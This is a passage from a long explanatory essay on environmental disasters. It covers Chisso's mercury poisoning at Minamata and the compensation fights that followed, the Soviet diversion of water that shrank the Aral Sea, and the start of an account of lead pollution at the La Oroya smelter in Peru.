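In July 1958 the health ministry told other ministries and local governments that the factory's waste had contaminated the fish. That September Chisso rerouted the acetaldehyde waste from the bay to the Minamata River. Hosokawa objected that if people near the river then fell ill, this would prove that the waste was to blame. From 1959 doctors found patients in villages that had been free of the disease, and contamination spread along the whole coast of the Shiranui Sea.

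Hosokawa was also running his own experiment. Every day for 78 days he gave a cat, number 400 in his records, wastewater from the acetaldehyde line. On 7 October 1959 it showed the symptoms of Minamata disease. He told the factory's managers, who kept the result secret and stopped his research. They let him resume in 1960, and more cats fell ill, but he resigned in 1962, still unable to publish. One cat is weak evidence, but the managers also knew about the new patients, and one of their own researchers had shown in 1951 that making acetaldehyde produced organic mercury, the class of compounds that includes methylmercury.

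Late in 1959 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry ordered Chisso to move its outlet back to the bay and treat its wastewater by the end of the year. The company started a treatment plant in December, and most residents believed the danger would soon be over. The equipment was not designed to remove mercury and let dissolved methylmercury through, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment acknowledges in *Fifty Years of Minamata Disease, Origin of Japan's Environmental Problems*. Chisso gave the university's researchers a fake sample, according to the European Environment Agency.

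### Rival theories

The Kumamoto team identified organic mercury as the poison in July 1959. This took nearly three years, partly because nobody at the factory would say what went into its processes. The prefecture had known since 1952 that Chisso used mercury, from a document the company submitted after fishermen complained, but no one used this information. When the researchers asked Chisso in 1957 about the factory's organic chemicals, the company mentioned only vinyl chloride, and they spent years studying the wrong production line.

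Chisso and the trade ministry replied to the team with two main objections. They said that similar factories elsewhere had no patients around them, and that Chisso used inorganic mercury, while the poison was organic. The second objection was dishonest on Chisso's part, given the 1951 result. The first was harder to answer at the time. Researchers have since found that Chisso made far more acetaldehyde than other producers and generated more methylmercury per tonne. Its water, drawn close to the sea, also contained chloride, which turned the methylmercury into a form that evaporated easily and escaped during distillation.

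The industry and its allies also proposed other causes. An executive of the chemical industry's association suggested explosives that the military had dumped in the bay. Kiyoura Raisaku, a professor in Tokyo, blamed amines, which are chemicals related to ammonia. Another professor blamed rotten fish, although people in Minamata ate their fish fresh. In 1960 a committee of Tokyo academics, funded mostly by Chisso, began casting doubt on the mercury theory.

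These theories did not have to be convincing to protect Chisso, because officials kept treating the cause as unsettled and so counted none of the harm against the company. In November 1959 a health ministry committee named organic mercury as the poison but did not name its source, after an official had told the committee's representative not to blame the factory. The ministry then dissolved the committee without explanation. In 2006 Japan's Ministry of the Environment conceded that by about November 1959 the government should have recognized that Chisso was very likely the source. It thought fear for the local economy and national growth probably explained the inaction.

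### Sympathy money

Chisso had bought off complaints before. In 1926 it paid the fishing cooperative 1,500 yen in "sympathy money", a term that admitted no fault, on condition that the cooperative never complain again. Furukawa had extracted the same promise from farmers downstream of its Ashio mine. Chisso and the cooperative signed another compensation contract in 1943.

In November 1959 the patients and their families began a sit-in outside the factory gate, demanding 3 million yen for each of 78 patients. They had little money and no income from fishing, and a mediation committee that included the governor and the mayor pressed them to accept much less. On 30 December they signed an agreement under which Chisso would pay 300,000 yen for a death, 100,000 yen a year to an adult patient and 30,000 yen a year to a child. The payments would stop if Chisso's waste was later shown not to be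 the cause, and the patients could claim nothing more even if it was.

A bereaved family got a tenth of what it had asked for. On money alone, accepting was reasonable for a family that thought it had less than a one in ten chance of ever winning the full sum. A poor family that had heard ministries and professors deny the cause might well have thought so. Chisso knew from the cat 400 result that the families' chances in a fair hearing were much better. Keeping that result secret let the company pay less for a waiver that would protect it if the evidence became public.

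### Why fishing families counted for so little

Minamata had grown up around the factory. In 1960 at least 3,811 of the town's 19,819 workers worked at the factory, which paid half of the local taxes. Hashimoto Hikoshichi, who had developed the acetaldehyde process and managed the factory, served four terms as mayor between 1950 and 1970. In November 1959 the mayor at the time, the town council, the chamber of commerce and the factory's union were among those who asked the governor not to stop the wastewater, because they feared that stopping it would close the factory.

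The fishing families had little leverage over Chisso, since they did not work on its production lines and it did not need their fish. They could have sought public support, but their neighbors already shunned them because of early rumors that the disease was contagious, and later resented the payments they received. Some people hid their symptoms rather than apply for the money. When fishermen from around the Shiranui Sea broke into the factory in November 1959 and smashed its offices, the public largely sympathized with the factory.

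Chisso was important to the national economy as well as to the town. It made 9,159 tonnes of acetaldehyde in 1940 and did not reach that level again until 1955. Output then grew about fivefold to a peak of 45,200 tonnes in 1960, during the years when doctors were reporting the disease. Estimates of Chisso's share of national production range from a quarter to 40 per cent. In 1959 it also made 85 per cent of Japan's octanol, which the country had previously imported. Japan had a trade deficit at the time, and plastics were among its exports. In the late 1950s, trade ministry officials demanded every week that the agency responsible for water quality never ban the discharge.

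Japan's Ministry of the Environment has also said that the law of the time was inadequate to prevent serious pollution, but this explains only part of the failure. The Food Sanitation Act was available in 1956, and the Diet passed two water quality laws in 1958. In 2004 the Supreme Court held the state liable for not using its powers under the 1958 laws from the beginning of 1960.

### The second outbreak

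In 1962 a Kumamoto professor, Irukayama Katsuro, extracted methylmercury from sludge in the acetaldehyde line. His finding completed the explanation of the disease, but still nobody regulated the factory. Surveys had found high levels of mercury in the hair of healthy fishermen around the Shiranui Sea, with a median of 30 parts per million in Minamata, compared with 2.1 in Kumamoto city. The prefecture never gave the fishermen their results, and it stopped measuring in 1962.

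In 1965, doctors in Niigata, on the other side of Japan, reported organic mercury poisoning among people living along the Agano River. Showa Denko, the country's second-largest acetaldehyde producer, had made the chemical upstream at Kanose by the same process used at Minamata. The outbreak refuted the argument that there were no patients near similar factories. It affected more than 1,500 people, all of them after researchers had identified the poison at Minamata.

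The historian Timothy George explains in the Association for Asian Studies' *Minamata as a Window on Modern Japan* that the Niigata victims did not face the same economic and social pressure against suing as those in Minamata, because most lived downstream from Kanose rather than in the factory's own town. They sued Showa Denko in 1967. Their contacts with the Minamata patients encouraged a group of families there to sue Chisso in 1969, ten years after the waiver.

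### Who or what stopped the discharge

Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde at Minamata on 18 May 1968. On 26 September the government announced that waste from the Chisso and Showa Denko factories had caused the disease.

The victims arguably deserve credit for the end of production. The Niigata lawsuit was already under way, and early in 1968 patients from Niigata had visited Minamata, where residents formed the first citizens' group to support the sick. Chisso could expect a lawsuit of its own. Public anger about pollution was also growing in several parts of Japan, which gave Chisso another reason not to delay closing a production line that was already old and due to shut.

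The evidence for obsolescence is stronger. German chemists had developed a way to make acetaldehyde from ethylene, which comes from petroleum, and the first plants to use it opened around 1960. Ethylene soon became cheaper than acetylene, and Japanese companies switched. Chisso's output at Minamata peaked in 1960, when its victims had almost no influence. No court or ministry ordered the line to close, and the families sued only after it had closed. Showa Denko stopped its own acetaldehyde production in January 1965, months before anyone reported the Niigata outbreak, so neither lawsuits nor publicity about that outbreak can have caused the closure. The chronology in *Minamata Disease The History and Measures*, published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives the same order of events.

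The government's timing also fits this explanation. It had enough evidence to name Chisso in 1959, and conclusive evidence by 1962 or, at the latest, after Niigata. But it didn't name the company until four months after doing so had stopped threatening production. Victims may have hastened the closure a little, but it would probably have happened around the same time without them.

The European Environment Agency argues that demands for proof let Chisso put off the search for a simple alternative technology. This is fair for the 1960s, but in 1956 the ethylene process was not yet on the market, and Chisso would have had to keep the waste out of the sea or make less acetaldehyde. Either would have cost money, though the fivefold growth in output suggests that the company could have afforded to spend a good deal.

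Patients had more effect on what other companies did afterwards. In 1973, reports of a possible third outbreak, on the nearby Ariake Sea, made people stop buying fish from there. Doctors disputed the diagnoses, but the alarm led the government to press caustic soda makers to give up their mercury-based process. They had all done so by 1986. At Minamata, mercury remained in the mud. Chisso, the state and the prefecture paid for dredging and filling part of the bay until 1990, and nets closed off the bay until October 1997, as the University of Liverpool's *Mercury* records.

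### The lawsuit and the shareholders' meeting

The families who sued Chisso in 1969 had help from outside the town. Ui Jun, an engineering student, and the photographer Kuwabara Shisei had visited a doctor at the factory in 1962 and found a note about the cat experiments. Kuwabara photographed the note while the doctor was out of the room, and Hosokawa confirmed that it was genuine. Hosokawa was dying of lung cancer in 1970 when he testified from his hospital bed about cat 400 and his warning against moving the outlet.

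Lawyers from across the country worked on the case, and students joined support groups in Kumamoto and Tokyo. Even Chisso's older union declared in 1968 that it was ashamed of having done nothing for the patients. One of the lawyers suggested that patients and supporters each buy a single Chisso share so that they could attend the annual meeting. In November 1970, patients in the white robes of Buddhist pilgrims confronted the company's president on the stage of a hall in Osaka. They could not outvote the other shareholders, but the executives had to face them, and newspapers covered the confrontation. Two patients traveled to the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in 1972, and that year *Life* magazine published W. Eugene Smith's photographs of Minamata.

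On 20 March 1973 the Kumamoto District Court found Chisso negligent and declared the 1959 contract void because it had exploited the families' poverty and ignorance. The court awarded between 16 and 18 million yen per patient. For a death, this was up to 60 times the sympathy money set in 1959, although prices had more than doubled since then. That July, patients who had staged a long sit-in at Chisso's Tokyo headquarters negotiated an agreement that extended similar payments, with pensions and medical costs, to everyone the authorities certified as a patient.

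The judgment raised the cost of polluting for every company in Japan, but it came five years after the mercury discharge at Minamata had ended.

### Who counts as a patient

Because certified patients now received large payments, the dispute moved from the cause of the disease to its definition. In 1971 the new Environment Agency had told prefectures to certify anyone with a characteristic symptom, such as numbness on both sides of the body, who had clearly eaten contaminated fish. Applications rose sharply after the 1973 agreement, and in 1977 the agency began to require a combination of symptoms. The following year Kumamoto Prefecture started borrowing money to help Chisso pay compensation, which gave the authorities a financial reason to certify fewer people.

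The stricter rule had a weak medical basis. *Health Effects of Methylmercury in Coastal Areas of the Yatsushiro Sea* notes that surveys along the Agano River had already found milder cases, some with only a loss of sensation. In 1998 Japan's psychiatry and neurology society judged the rule invalid. The authorities did not follow even their own standard. By 1992 they had certified only 316 of 944 people who met the 1977 criteria.

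Two political settlements covered many of those left out. In 1995–1996 about 10,000 people received 2.6 million yen each and had to drop their claims. Neither Chisso nor the state accepted liability, so in substance this was another sympathy-money contract. Applications rose again after the Supreme Court held the state liable in 2004, and a 2009 law offered 2.1 million yen to people with numbness who had lived in specified areas during specified years. It closed to new applicants in 2012. Certification almost stopped. *Lessons From an Early-stage Epidemiological Study of Minamata Disease* gives the total number of certified patients in Kumamoto and Kagoshima prefectures as 2,273 in September 2011 and 2,282 in January 2019, although tens of thousands of residents are thought to have symptoms.

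People not covered by the 2009 scheme sued, and three district courts ruled differently. In September 2023 the Osaka court recognized all 128 plaintiffs as patients, awarded them 2.75 million yen each and found the state liable along with Chisso and the prefecture. In March 2024 the Kumamoto court accepted that 25 of 144 plaintiffs had the disease but dismissed every claim because a 20-year time limit had expired. A month later the Niigata court recognized 26 of 47 plaintiffs and awarded them 4 million yen each from Showa Denko's successor. It declined to enforce the time limit against them but found the state not liable.

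Much depended on when the 20-year period began. The Osaka court counted from diagnosis, while the Kumamoto court counted from the onset of symptoms, a standard that is hard to meet for people who spent decades hiding their numbness from their neighbors.

The state appealed the Osaka ruling, and the environment ministry called the court's reasoning "not science", according to 河野 (2023) in the business magazine Toyo Keizai (*国が控訴｢水俣病訴訟｣本質は食中毒事件の新見解*). The ministry has a point, since numbness has many causes and a court can't easily tell which one applies to a person in their seventies. But the cause is so hard to establish now largely because the authorities never examined the exposed population. According to *Survey of the Extent of the Persisting Effects of Methylmercury Pollution*, about 500,000 people may have eaten contaminated fish, and there have been very few comprehensive surveys.

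The state publicly apologizes for having let the harm spread, yet it has kept the 1977 criteria and continues to contest the claims. In May 2024 ministry officials cut off the microphones of patients' representatives who spoke for more than three minutes at a meeting with the environment minister, who later apologized. The Niigata plaintiffs were still arguing their appeal at the Tokyo High Court on 20 October 2026, as the Communist Party newspaper しんぶん赤旗 reported in *水俣被害者 救済早く* (2026).

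Opposition legislators have tried to replace the closed scheme with a new relief law. Their bill lapsed without a vote in the lower house in 2025 and again in the upper house in 2026. On 19 November 2026 the Constitutional Democratic Party approved another bill, according to *立憲、水俣病被害者救済の新法案を了承* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞.

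## The Aral Sea: a fishery and a climate given up for cotton

In 1960 the Aral Sea, a salt lake in the deserts of Soviet Central Asia, was the fourth largest lake in the world. Two rivers fed it, the Amu Darya from the south and the Syr Darya from the east, and none flowed out. Over the next thirty years Soviet farms took almost all of the rivers' water, much of it for cotton, and the lake lost two-thirds of its volume. At Minamata, Chisso and the ministries could delay action for years by disputing the cause of the harm. At the Aral Sea the cause was hardly in doubt, and the planners had expected the lake to shrink, but this did very little to help the people who lived beside it.

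The northern shore, with the fishing port of Aralsk, was in the Soviet republic of Kazakhstan. The southern shore, with the port of Moynaq and the Amu Darya delta, was in Karakalpakstan, an autonomous republic inside Uzbekistan and the homeland of the Karakalpaks, a Turkic people. Most of the irrigated land lay upstream of both.

### Why the lake shrank

A lake with no outlet loses water almost entirely by evaporation. Its level holds steady when rivers and rain together supply as much as evaporates. The American geographer Micklin (1991), in *The Water Management Crisis in Soviet Central Asia*, worked out the average annual balance from Soviet data, in cubic kilometers and leaving out a little groundwater:

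| Period | River inflow | Rain and snow | Evaporation | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1960 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 62.8 | +0.8 |
| 1961–1974 | 37.7 | 7.7 | 61.2 | −15.8 |
| 1974–1985 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 53.1 | −36.4 |

For an average year in the last period the sum is

10.1 + 6.6 − 53.1 = −36.4 km³

The lake then covered 51,110 square kilometers on average, so the loss was equal to a layer of water 71 centimeters deep. The measured level fell at the same rate between 1976 and 1989. Salt stayed behind as the water evaporated, and by 1989 the lake was nearly as salty as the ocean:

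| | 1960 | 1971 | 1976 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (meters above sea level) | 53.4 | 51.1 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| Area (km²) | 68,000 | 60,200 | 55,700 | 40,400 |
| Volume (km³) | 1,090 | 925 | 763 | 370 |
| Salinity (grams per liter) | 10 | 11 | 14 | 30 |

The irrigated area in the basin grew by half, from about 5 million hectares in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1989. Irrigation's water consumption more than doubled, from about 40 to over 90 cubic kilometers a year, out of an average river flow of 110. Earlier irrigation had barely affected the lake because, as Resources for the Future's *The Disappearing Aral Sea* explains, canals mostly took water that would otherwise have evaporated or soaked away along the rivers and in their deltas. By the 1960s, little of that water was left to take. The new farmland also used water less efficiently. Dry soil absorbed huge volumes in places such as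 the Hungry Steppe along the Syr Darya, reservoirs lost water to evaporation, and new drains emptied into desert hollows instead of back into the rivers.

In 1980, total withdrawals in the basin were about 143 cubic kilometers, of which irrigation took 120. The total was more than the rivers carried because farms downstream reused water that drained off fields upstream. The Karakum Canal carries Amu Darya water 1,300 kilometers across Turkmenistan. Micklin calculates that its diversions up to 1986 were only 15 per cent of the inflow needed to keep the lake at its 1960 level, although Soviet critics often blamed the canal for the lake's decline.

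Drought worsened the lake's decline in the mid-1970s, but the canals largely protected the farms. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Aral in Crisis*, a Soviet-era article, the canals kept delivering their designated volumes through successive droughts, even in 1974–75, when the Syr Darya's flow was 38 per cent below average. The lake received whatever was left, so it absorbed most of the shortage.

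A shrinking lake eventually stops shrinking because less water evaporates from a smaller surface. From 1974 to 1985, evaporation exceeded rainfall by about 0.91 meters a year. An annual inflow of 10.1 cubic kilometers can replace that loss over roughly 11,000 square kilometers, a sixth of the lake's area in 1960.

### What a cubic meter of water was worth

Soviet leaders had wanted the rivers for cotton long before 1960. In *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, Siegelbaum finds the attitude behind the canals in a 1939 speech by Usman Iusupov, the head of Uzbekistan's Communist Party, who was not content to leave the rivers as they were. When work on the Karakum Canal began in 1954, Soviet experts thought the sea was worth sacrificing if crops could be grown in the desert, according to National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'*.

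The planners had a calculation to support this view. Micklin's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, citing Soviet publications from 1958 to 1978, describes how experts compared the economic value of a cubic meter of river water used for irrigation with its value in the lake. They concluded that irrigation was worth far more, and some considered it desirable and inevitable that the lake would shrink to a small pool of brine.

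Rough figures show why this seemed obvious. The lake produced 48,000 tonnes of fish in 1957 from an inflow of about 55 cubic kilometers, or less than a gram of fish per cubic meter of water. A hectare of irrigated land received about 18,500 cubic meters in 1980. At a typical yield of 2.5 tonnes of raw cotton per hectare, each cubic meter produced about 135 grams. A tonne of fish would have had to be worth about 150 times as much as a tonne of raw cotton to justify leaving the water in the rivers.

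But this kind of average hides how the harm grew as the lake dried. Taking the first few cubic kilometers did almost no harm, while later withdrawals made the water too salty for the native fish to breed and brought the catch to zero. The calculation also counted only what people sold. The planners said the lake had little effect on the climate beyond its shore. They predicted salt on the dry bed would form a hard crust that the wind could not lift, and a few optimists thought the bed might be farmed. The planners didn't listen to other scientists who warned of serious damage, and Micklin judges that even these warnings proved too mild.

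Cotton was also worth less than the planners had assumed. *Asia's Environments* (2021) notes that they kept expanding cotton land well into the 1980s, although the damage to the lake was plain by the mid-1960s. Yet according to the United Nations University, cotton output in most of the Central Asian republics fell after 1980 despite the additional irrigation, partly because the water was becoming saltier. Another Soviet-era text, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Fate of the Aral Sea*, acknowledges that billions of rubles invested in cotton had brought the region no prosperity, and that planting it year after year had worn out the soil.

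### Who could object

The decision belonged to a ministry in Moscow, more than 2,000 kilometers from the lake. According to Water Unites' *Water usage and management in the Soviet Union*, the Union-wide water ministry controlled all the country's water, and the republics' ministries mainly carried out its orders. Residents could not vote these officials out or sue them in an independent court. Newspapers said little about the lake until the mid-1980s, though scientists discussed it in specialist journals. Fishermen couldn't gain anything by refusing to work, because the state was already prepared to lose their fish. Central Asian leaders, who might have spoken for them, also depended on cotton, and they asked Moscow to bring in more water from Siberia.

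Engineers had designed a canal about 2,500 kilometers long to bring 27 cubic kilometers of water a year south from Siberian rivers. Russian writers campaigned against it, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government stopped the work in August 1986. Micklin attributes the decision mainly to the cost. Stopping the canal, as the campaigners asked, would save the state money, which its new leaders already wanted to do.

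The Uzbek campaign that followed asked it to spend. After Gorbachev relaxed censorship, the writers' union of Uzbekistan formed a committee of about 80 people in 1987 to save the Aral. It raised money through public events, including a telethon. In the same year the scientist A. S. Monin published articles in the journal Novy Mir criticizing the agencies responsible, as EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* recounts. In 1988 writers and scientists traveled 13,000 kilometers around the region and found that local officials were not carrying out an order to plant less cotton.

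That September the government promised to raise the guaranteed inflow to 20–21 cubic kilometers a year by 2005 and to start no large new irrigation systems after 1990. In June 1989 the Karakalpak writer Tulepbergen Kaipbergenov told the Soviet congress that no river water had reached the lake in the first five months of that year. By early 1991 the state had laid 1,900 kilometers of water pipe and installed desalination equipment for 580,000 people. These measures gave residents some relief without using water that the farms wanted.

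The promised inflow would not have restored the lake. Micklin estimates that if all of it had gone to the southern part, the water would have settled five meters below its 1989 level at twice the salinity. He also estimates that rebuilding canals to save 15 cubic kilometers of water a year would have cost 40 to 53 billion rubles, or 1.6 to 2.1 billion a year over 25 years, ignoring interest. The highest published estimate of the damage was 1.5 to 2 billion rubles a year for the whole region, and a study of the lower Amu Darya alone found only 93 million. Using the highest estimate in the inequality w × H > A, even a government that gave residents a weight of 1 would barely have broken even.

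These figures are weak because the Soviet state set its own prices and nobody had properly counted the illness. Waiting also made the lake more expensive to protect. In 1960 the state could have protected it by not irrigating new land, and would have lost only future cotton. By 1988 millions of people lived off irrigated farms, so protecting the lake threatened their livelihoods.

### Lost work, salt and a harsher climate

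Fishing and the trades that depended on it had reportedly employed 60,000 people in the 1950s. By the early 1980s the commercial catch was zero. The state kept the canneries at Aralsk and Moynaq open for a while by shipping in frozen fish from as far away as the Atlantic and Pacific, but the canneries laid off most of their workers. More than 40,000 people left the districts along the Kazakh shore, and some fishing villages emptied completely. In the Amu Darya delta, where trappers had taken 650,000 muskrat skins in 1960, the annual harvest fell to 2,500.

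The salt crust that planners had predicted never formed. Soviet scientists confirmed 29 large dust storms on satellite images between 1975 and 1981, most of which blew across the Amu Darya delta. Estimates of the dust and salt leaving the dry bed ranged from 13 to 231 million tonnes a year. Field measurements suggest about 43 million, so the highest estimates were probably too high, but the sodium salts in even a light dusting can damage flowering crops.

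The climate changed as well. A large body of water cools the air in summer and warms it in winter. At Kungrad, about 100 kilometers south of the lake, the average May temperature rose by about 3 degrees Celsius between 1935–1960 and 1960–1981, and October became about a degree cooler. The growing season in the northern delta shortened by ten days, which forced some cotton farms to switch to rice, a crop that needs even more water.

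### Which illnesses the evidence supports

There is good evidence that people in the region were exposed to harmful substances. Cotton farms used large amounts of pesticide, which drained into the rivers. The head of the writers' committee told the Multinational Monitor (1990) that DDT and other banned pesticides were still in heavy use, citing tests by Uzbekistan's weather service. *Disturbance of Antioxidant Enzymes and Purine Metabolism in the Ejaculate of Men*, a study from the Kazakh side, reports high concentrations of such pesticides in soil, groundwater and residents' blood. *Organochlorine Pesticides and Salinity in Karakalpakstan, Uzbekistan* (2025) finds that they persist there at alarming levels. Drinking water had also become salty and polluted. Soviet scientists regarded this as the main reason for the rise in intestinal disease, especially among children, which is plausible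 because dirty water directly causes such disease.

It is also fairly clear that people in the region were in poor health. According to official figures from the late 1980s, infant mortality in Karakalpakstan was more than twice the Soviet average, and doctors there reported that most pregnant women were anemic. Tuberculosis was common, and in the early 2000s many cases were resistant to the standard drugs.

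The evidence is much weaker on how much of this illness came from the lake's disappearance. Dust seems the most likely cause of respiratory disease, so the most relevant study is one by Bennion and colleagues, who measured dust deposits and tested breathing in Karakalpakstan. *The Disappearing Lake*, a historical study of California's Salton Sea, reports that they saw some sign of weaker lungs where there was more dust but found no significant relationship. This doesn't prove the dust harmless, because a single survey can't follow children as they grow up. A second survey in the same summary found that many people rated their own health as poor, especially those worried about the environment. These ratings can reflect worry as well as illness, although the most worried people may already have moved away.

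Poor diet and frequent pregnancies are obvious alternative explanations for the anemia. A national survey in 1996 found that about 60 per cent of women in Uzbekistan were anemic, including in regions far from the lake. Infant deaths were common across rural Central Asia, where many hospitals lacked running water. Doctors had long underreported these deaths, so some of the apparent rise in the 1980s may have come from better records. Drug-resistant tuberculosis spreads mainly where patients can't complete their treatment.

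Some papers do little to separate these causes. *Lakes Drying and Their Adverse Effects on Human Health*, a systematic review, lists typhoid, hepatitis and brucellosis among the diseases prevalent near the Aral, but infected water, food and livestock spread these diseases wherever sanitation is poor. *The Health Status of the Reproductive System in Women* reports that lead in soil was far above the permitted limit, but also that it declined with distance from a factory.

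Some of the poverty came from the drying of the lake, though. Families who had lost the fishery had less money for food, and polluted wells made towns poorer. The drying probably damaged health substantially through lost income and bad water, but the effect of the dust remains uncertain.

### Independence and cotton income

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the decision moved from Moscow to Tashkent. Independence did not help, which suggests that rule from a distant imperial capital had not been the main problem. Islam Karimov, who had led Uzbekistan's Communist Party, became president and stayed in power until he died in 2016. His government needed foreign currency, and cotton was the largest export. The state told farms how much to grow, bought the crop below the world price and sold it abroad, so part of its income came directly from irrigated fields. Until about 2021, officials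 also sent students, teachers and other public employees to pick cotton, many of them under threat. Karakalpakstan was some 800 kilometers from the capital, and its people were a small minority.

Uzbekistan cut its cotton area by roughly a quarter during the 1990s, but it mostly planted wheat instead so that it could grow its own grain. Wheat needs less water than cotton but still needs a lot in a desert, and little of the water saved reached the lake.

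The Soviet breakup also made cooperation harder. Micklin and Aladin write in *Reclaiming the Aral Sea* that it ended the Siberian plan for good and left the new states competing for the same rivers. In 1992 the five Central Asian governments agreed to keep the Soviet division of the water, since any change would have left at least one of them with less. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Death of The Aral Sea*, Russian scientists said that year that new canals and equipment could save at least half of the rivers' flow, but there was neither the money nor the political will to install them. Micklin had earlier expected much smaller savings. He thought about 10 cubic kilometers a year was more realistic, and that even this would cost tens of billions of rubles.

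### A dam across the northern strait

The lake had split in two in the late 1980s, when the falling water exposed the bed between its small northern part and the much larger south. The Syr Darya flowed into the northern part, but much of its water ran on through a channel into the south and evaporated there. In 1992 local authorities in Kazakhstan closed the channel with a dike of sand and earth. The dike failed repeatedly, and a storm destroyed it in April 1999. But while it stood, the northern water rose and became less salty, which was good evidence that a stronger dam would work.

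In August 2005 Kazakhstan finished the Kok-Aral dam, which is about 13 kilometers long and has gates that release surplus water southward. The dam and repairs along the Syr Darya cost about $86 million, most of which the World Bank lent. The northern lake reached its planned level of 42 meters by the following spring, years ahead of the forecast, and its area grew from 2,550 square kilometers in 2003 to 3,300 in 2008. As the salinity fell, freshwater fish spread back from the river. Fishermen landed about 1,400 tonnes in 2006 and 7,100 in 2016. The 2016 catch was only 15 per cent of the whole lake's catch in 1957, but it was enough to reopen processing plants and bring some families back. The water has not returned to the old harbor at Aralsk.

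Evaporation explains most of the difference between north and south. At 0.91 meters a year, a lake of 3,300 square kilometers loses about 3 cubic kilometers of water annually, which the Syr Darya could supply even after irrigation. Holding the whole lake at its 1987 size would have required about 30 cubic kilometers a year. The narrow gap also helped, because a single dam could close it.

Politics was also easier in the north. The strait, the northern lake and the lower Syr Darya all lie in Kazakhstan, which had growing oil revenue and depended much less on cotton. After Soviet deliveries of winter fuel ended, Kyrgyzstan, upstream, stored less water for summer irrigation and released more in winter to generate electricity. Few farms needed water in winter, and some of it reached the lake. So the Kazakh government could help Aralsk without taking water from many of its own farmers. Residents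 may have gained a little influence after 1991, since their local officials built the first dike, but the low cost of the repair seems a better explanation for why it happened than any large gain in their power.

The Amu Darya had little water for a dam to hold. Most of the land it irrigates is in Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, and both would have had to give up production to refill the southern Aral. Uzbekistan has instead kept some shallow lakes in the delta and planted salt-tolerant shrubs on the dry bed to hold down the dust. It also produces natural gas from fields partly under the old lake bed, which is another reason for it not to refill the lake.

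### Karakalpakstan since 2022

In June 2022 President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, Karimov's successor, proposed constitutional changes that would have removed Karakalpakstan's right to hold a referendum on leaving Uzbekistan. Thousands of people protested in Nukus, the regional capital, on 1 and 2 July. Security forces broke up the crowds, and at least 21 people died. Mirziyoyev flew to Nukus and withdrew the proposal, but in January 2023 a court sentenced Dauletmurat Tajimuratov, a lawyer and journalist whom it considered the leader of the protests, to 16 years in prison.

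Residents had stopped a national government plan within days, while decades of complaints about water had achieved much less. But Tashkent gave up almost nothing by leaving an old clause in the constitution, whereas sending tens of cubic kilometers of water north would have dried out farms that supported far more people than live in Karakalpakstan. The protesters were also defending their republic's status rather than asking for water, although resentment over poverty and the lost sea probably contributed to the protests.

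The northern lake is now much healthier than the southern one. It held 21.4 cubic kilometers of water in 2024, and Kazakhstan plans to raise the dam. The shallow eastern basin of the southern lake dried out completely in the summer of 2014. According to *The Aral Sea*, a history of the lake, all the basins together then held 4 per cent of the 1960 volume. The eastern basin has since filled and emptied with the seasons. Satellite images from August 2026 show the southern lake as a strip along its western side. The Amu Darya no longer reaches the lake and ends in a lagoon 27 kilometers from Moynaq.

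The river may soon carry even less. In 2022 the Taliban government of Afghanistan began digging the Qosh Tepa canal, which would take Amu Darya water about 285 kilometers across the country's north to irrigate some 550,000 hectares. Work was due to finish around 2028. Estimates of how much the canal would take range from 6 to 10 cubic kilometers a year, or 8 to 14 per cent of the river's average flow. Afghanistan did not sign the 1992 agreement, and it has a reasonable claim to water that partly rises in its own mountains and that its neighbors have used for decades. Uzbekistan, now downstream itself, has held talks with the Taliban about the canal, but the Afghan officials who decide how much to take will not have to live with the shortage.

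## La Oroya and Taranto: towns that depend on the plant that harms them

In La Oroya, a smelting town in the Peruvian Andes, and Taranto, a port in southern Italy, the plant that made residents ill also paid many of their wages, whereas the fishing towns on the Aral Sea earned almost nothing from the cotton farming that drained it. Many workers in La Oroya and Taranto fought to keep their plant open. Residents of both towns sued and won, but Peru has carried out very little of what the judges ordered. Italian governments kept Taranto's steelworks running in spite of the courts from 2012 until the autumn of 2026, when a court order shut down the furnaces.

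### How lead reached the children of La Oroya

La Oroya has about 33,000 people and lies in a steep valley that traps smoke. An American company opened a copper smelter there in 1922, and the works later added lead, zinc and several minor metals. Such polymetallic plants, which extract several metals from mixed ores, emit metal as well as sulfur dioxide. Some of the lead, arsenic and cadmium in the ore turns to vapor in the furnace and condenses into very fine particles as the gas cools. Filters can catch most of these particles, but at La Oroya some of the gas leaked out of the buildings close to the ground without passing through them. The smelter was putting about two tons of lead into the air every day, according to the St Louis Despatch's *A toxic bargain* (2006).

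The particles settle on streets, floors and food. Small children swallow the dust when they put their hands in their mouths, and they absorb up to half of the lead in it, several times the share that adults absorb. Lead behaves like calcium in the body, so it enters developing nerve cells and builds up in bone. It lowers intelligence at doses that cause no visible illness. It doesn't break down, so old dust keeps poisoning children after a smelter stops.

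Four surveys measured the lead in residents' blood, in micrograms per deciliter (µg/dL). The World Health Organization's limit at the time was 10.

| Date | Tested by | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | Health ministry | 346 children aged 2 to 10 | Average 33.6; 99 per cent above 10 |
| 2000–2001 | Doe Run, the smelter's owner | 1,198 residents | Average 2.5 times the limit |
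| 2004–2005 | Health ministry | 788 children under 7 in the district nearest the smelter | Average about 36; all but one above 10 |
| 2005 | Saint Louis University | 360 people in La Oroya and a nearby town | Nearly three-quarters of La Oroya's children at two to four times the limit |

Nearly 20 per cent of the children in the 1999 survey needed urgent hospital treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Firm's Smelter Choking Peruvian Town*.

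Leaded gasoline, which Peru still used, is unlikely to account for all the lead in the children's blood. The ministry's *Blood Lead Study on a Selected Group of the Population* compared children according to the traffic near them. Children in the United States averaged about 15 µg/dL in the late 1970s, when most American cars burned leaded gasoline, and La Oroya's average was more than twice that. According to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, the Saint Louis team also found antimony at about 30 times the US average. Antimony is present in La Oroya's ores but not in leaded gasoline.

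Dividing the blame among the smelter's owners is harder. Doe Run, which bought the complex in 1997, has blamed its predecessors, including the Peruvian state. Dust from 75 years of smelting must account for some of the lead that children swallowed in 1999. But the smelter was adding two tons of new lead a day, and the averages show no improvement between 1999 and 2005.

### Extensions for Doe Run

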